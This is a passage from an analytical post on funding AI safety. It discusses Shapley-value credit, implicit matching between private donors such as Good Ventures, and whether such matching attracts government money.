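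Another commenter suggested the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides credit so that the shares add up to the total. If a project needs all four of the parties involved, each gets a quarter. The rule works well for an annual report, but it can mislead a donor who is deciding whether to give. The post's example is a small contribution that would allow a project worth $1 billion to succeed when it would otherwise fail. A donor who counted only a tiny share of the credit might not give, and the full $1 billion of value would be lost.

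### Implicit matches between private donors

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes how one private donor can attract money from another without a formal match. Many of Coefficient's strongest grantees want only a minority of their funding from a single source such as Good Ventures. If a group limits Good Ventures to about half its budget, each dollar from another donor lets Good Ventures add about one more. If the limit is one third, it could add 50 cents.

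This works only if Good Ventures wants to give more than the limit allows. If the group already has all the money it can use, a new donor's dollar replaces one from Good Ventures.

The value of the match also depends on what Good Ventures would otherwise have done with its money. Suppose it would have funded another AI safety group that was 90 per cent as good. Then v and g are 1, w is 0.9, and a dollar that attracts a second dollar is worth 1.10 rather than 2. The match is worth more if the money would otherwise have gone unspent because Coefficient had too few grantmakers.

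Coefficient Giving says it can typically point other donors to grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. Its reasons include implicit matches and good projects that Good Ventures prefers not to fund, such as some conservative policy groups. Coefficient published the estimate while trying to recruit donors and did not show how it was calculated.

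The arithmetic of implicit matches mostly doesn't apply to governments. A gift would attract public money this way only if the government wanted to spend more but couldn't because of a limit on its share. The Treasury and Congress can raise the budgets of UK AISI and CAISI without waiting for a donor. A public grant might reduce a nonprofit's dependence on Good Ventures and so let it accept more of Good Ventures' money, but that would be public money attracting private money, which r does not measure.

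A legislature can create such a limit deliberately. US law used to cap the country's share of contributions to the Global Fund at 33 per cent, partly to draw in other donors, according to KFF's *The Trump Administration's Foreign Aid Review*. Under that rule, the US could give about 49 cents for each dollar from other donors. The cap lapsed in March 2025, and the US has since pledged $4.6 billion of the $12.68 billion promised for 2026 to 2028, or about 36 per cent. No similar law appears to cover AI safety.

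Coefficient's other argument for having more donors, that policy groups benefit from funders who suit their political context, may apply better to governments. An official who distrusts Good Ventures might be more willing to fund a group that gets most of its money elsewhere, so a new donor could attract public money by making the group look more independent.

No AI safety funder appears to have published an estimate of r. Coefficient's figure of two to five compares the value of private grants. Founders Pledge discusses the weaknesses of public bodies but doesn't estimate how its grants affect those bodies' budgets.
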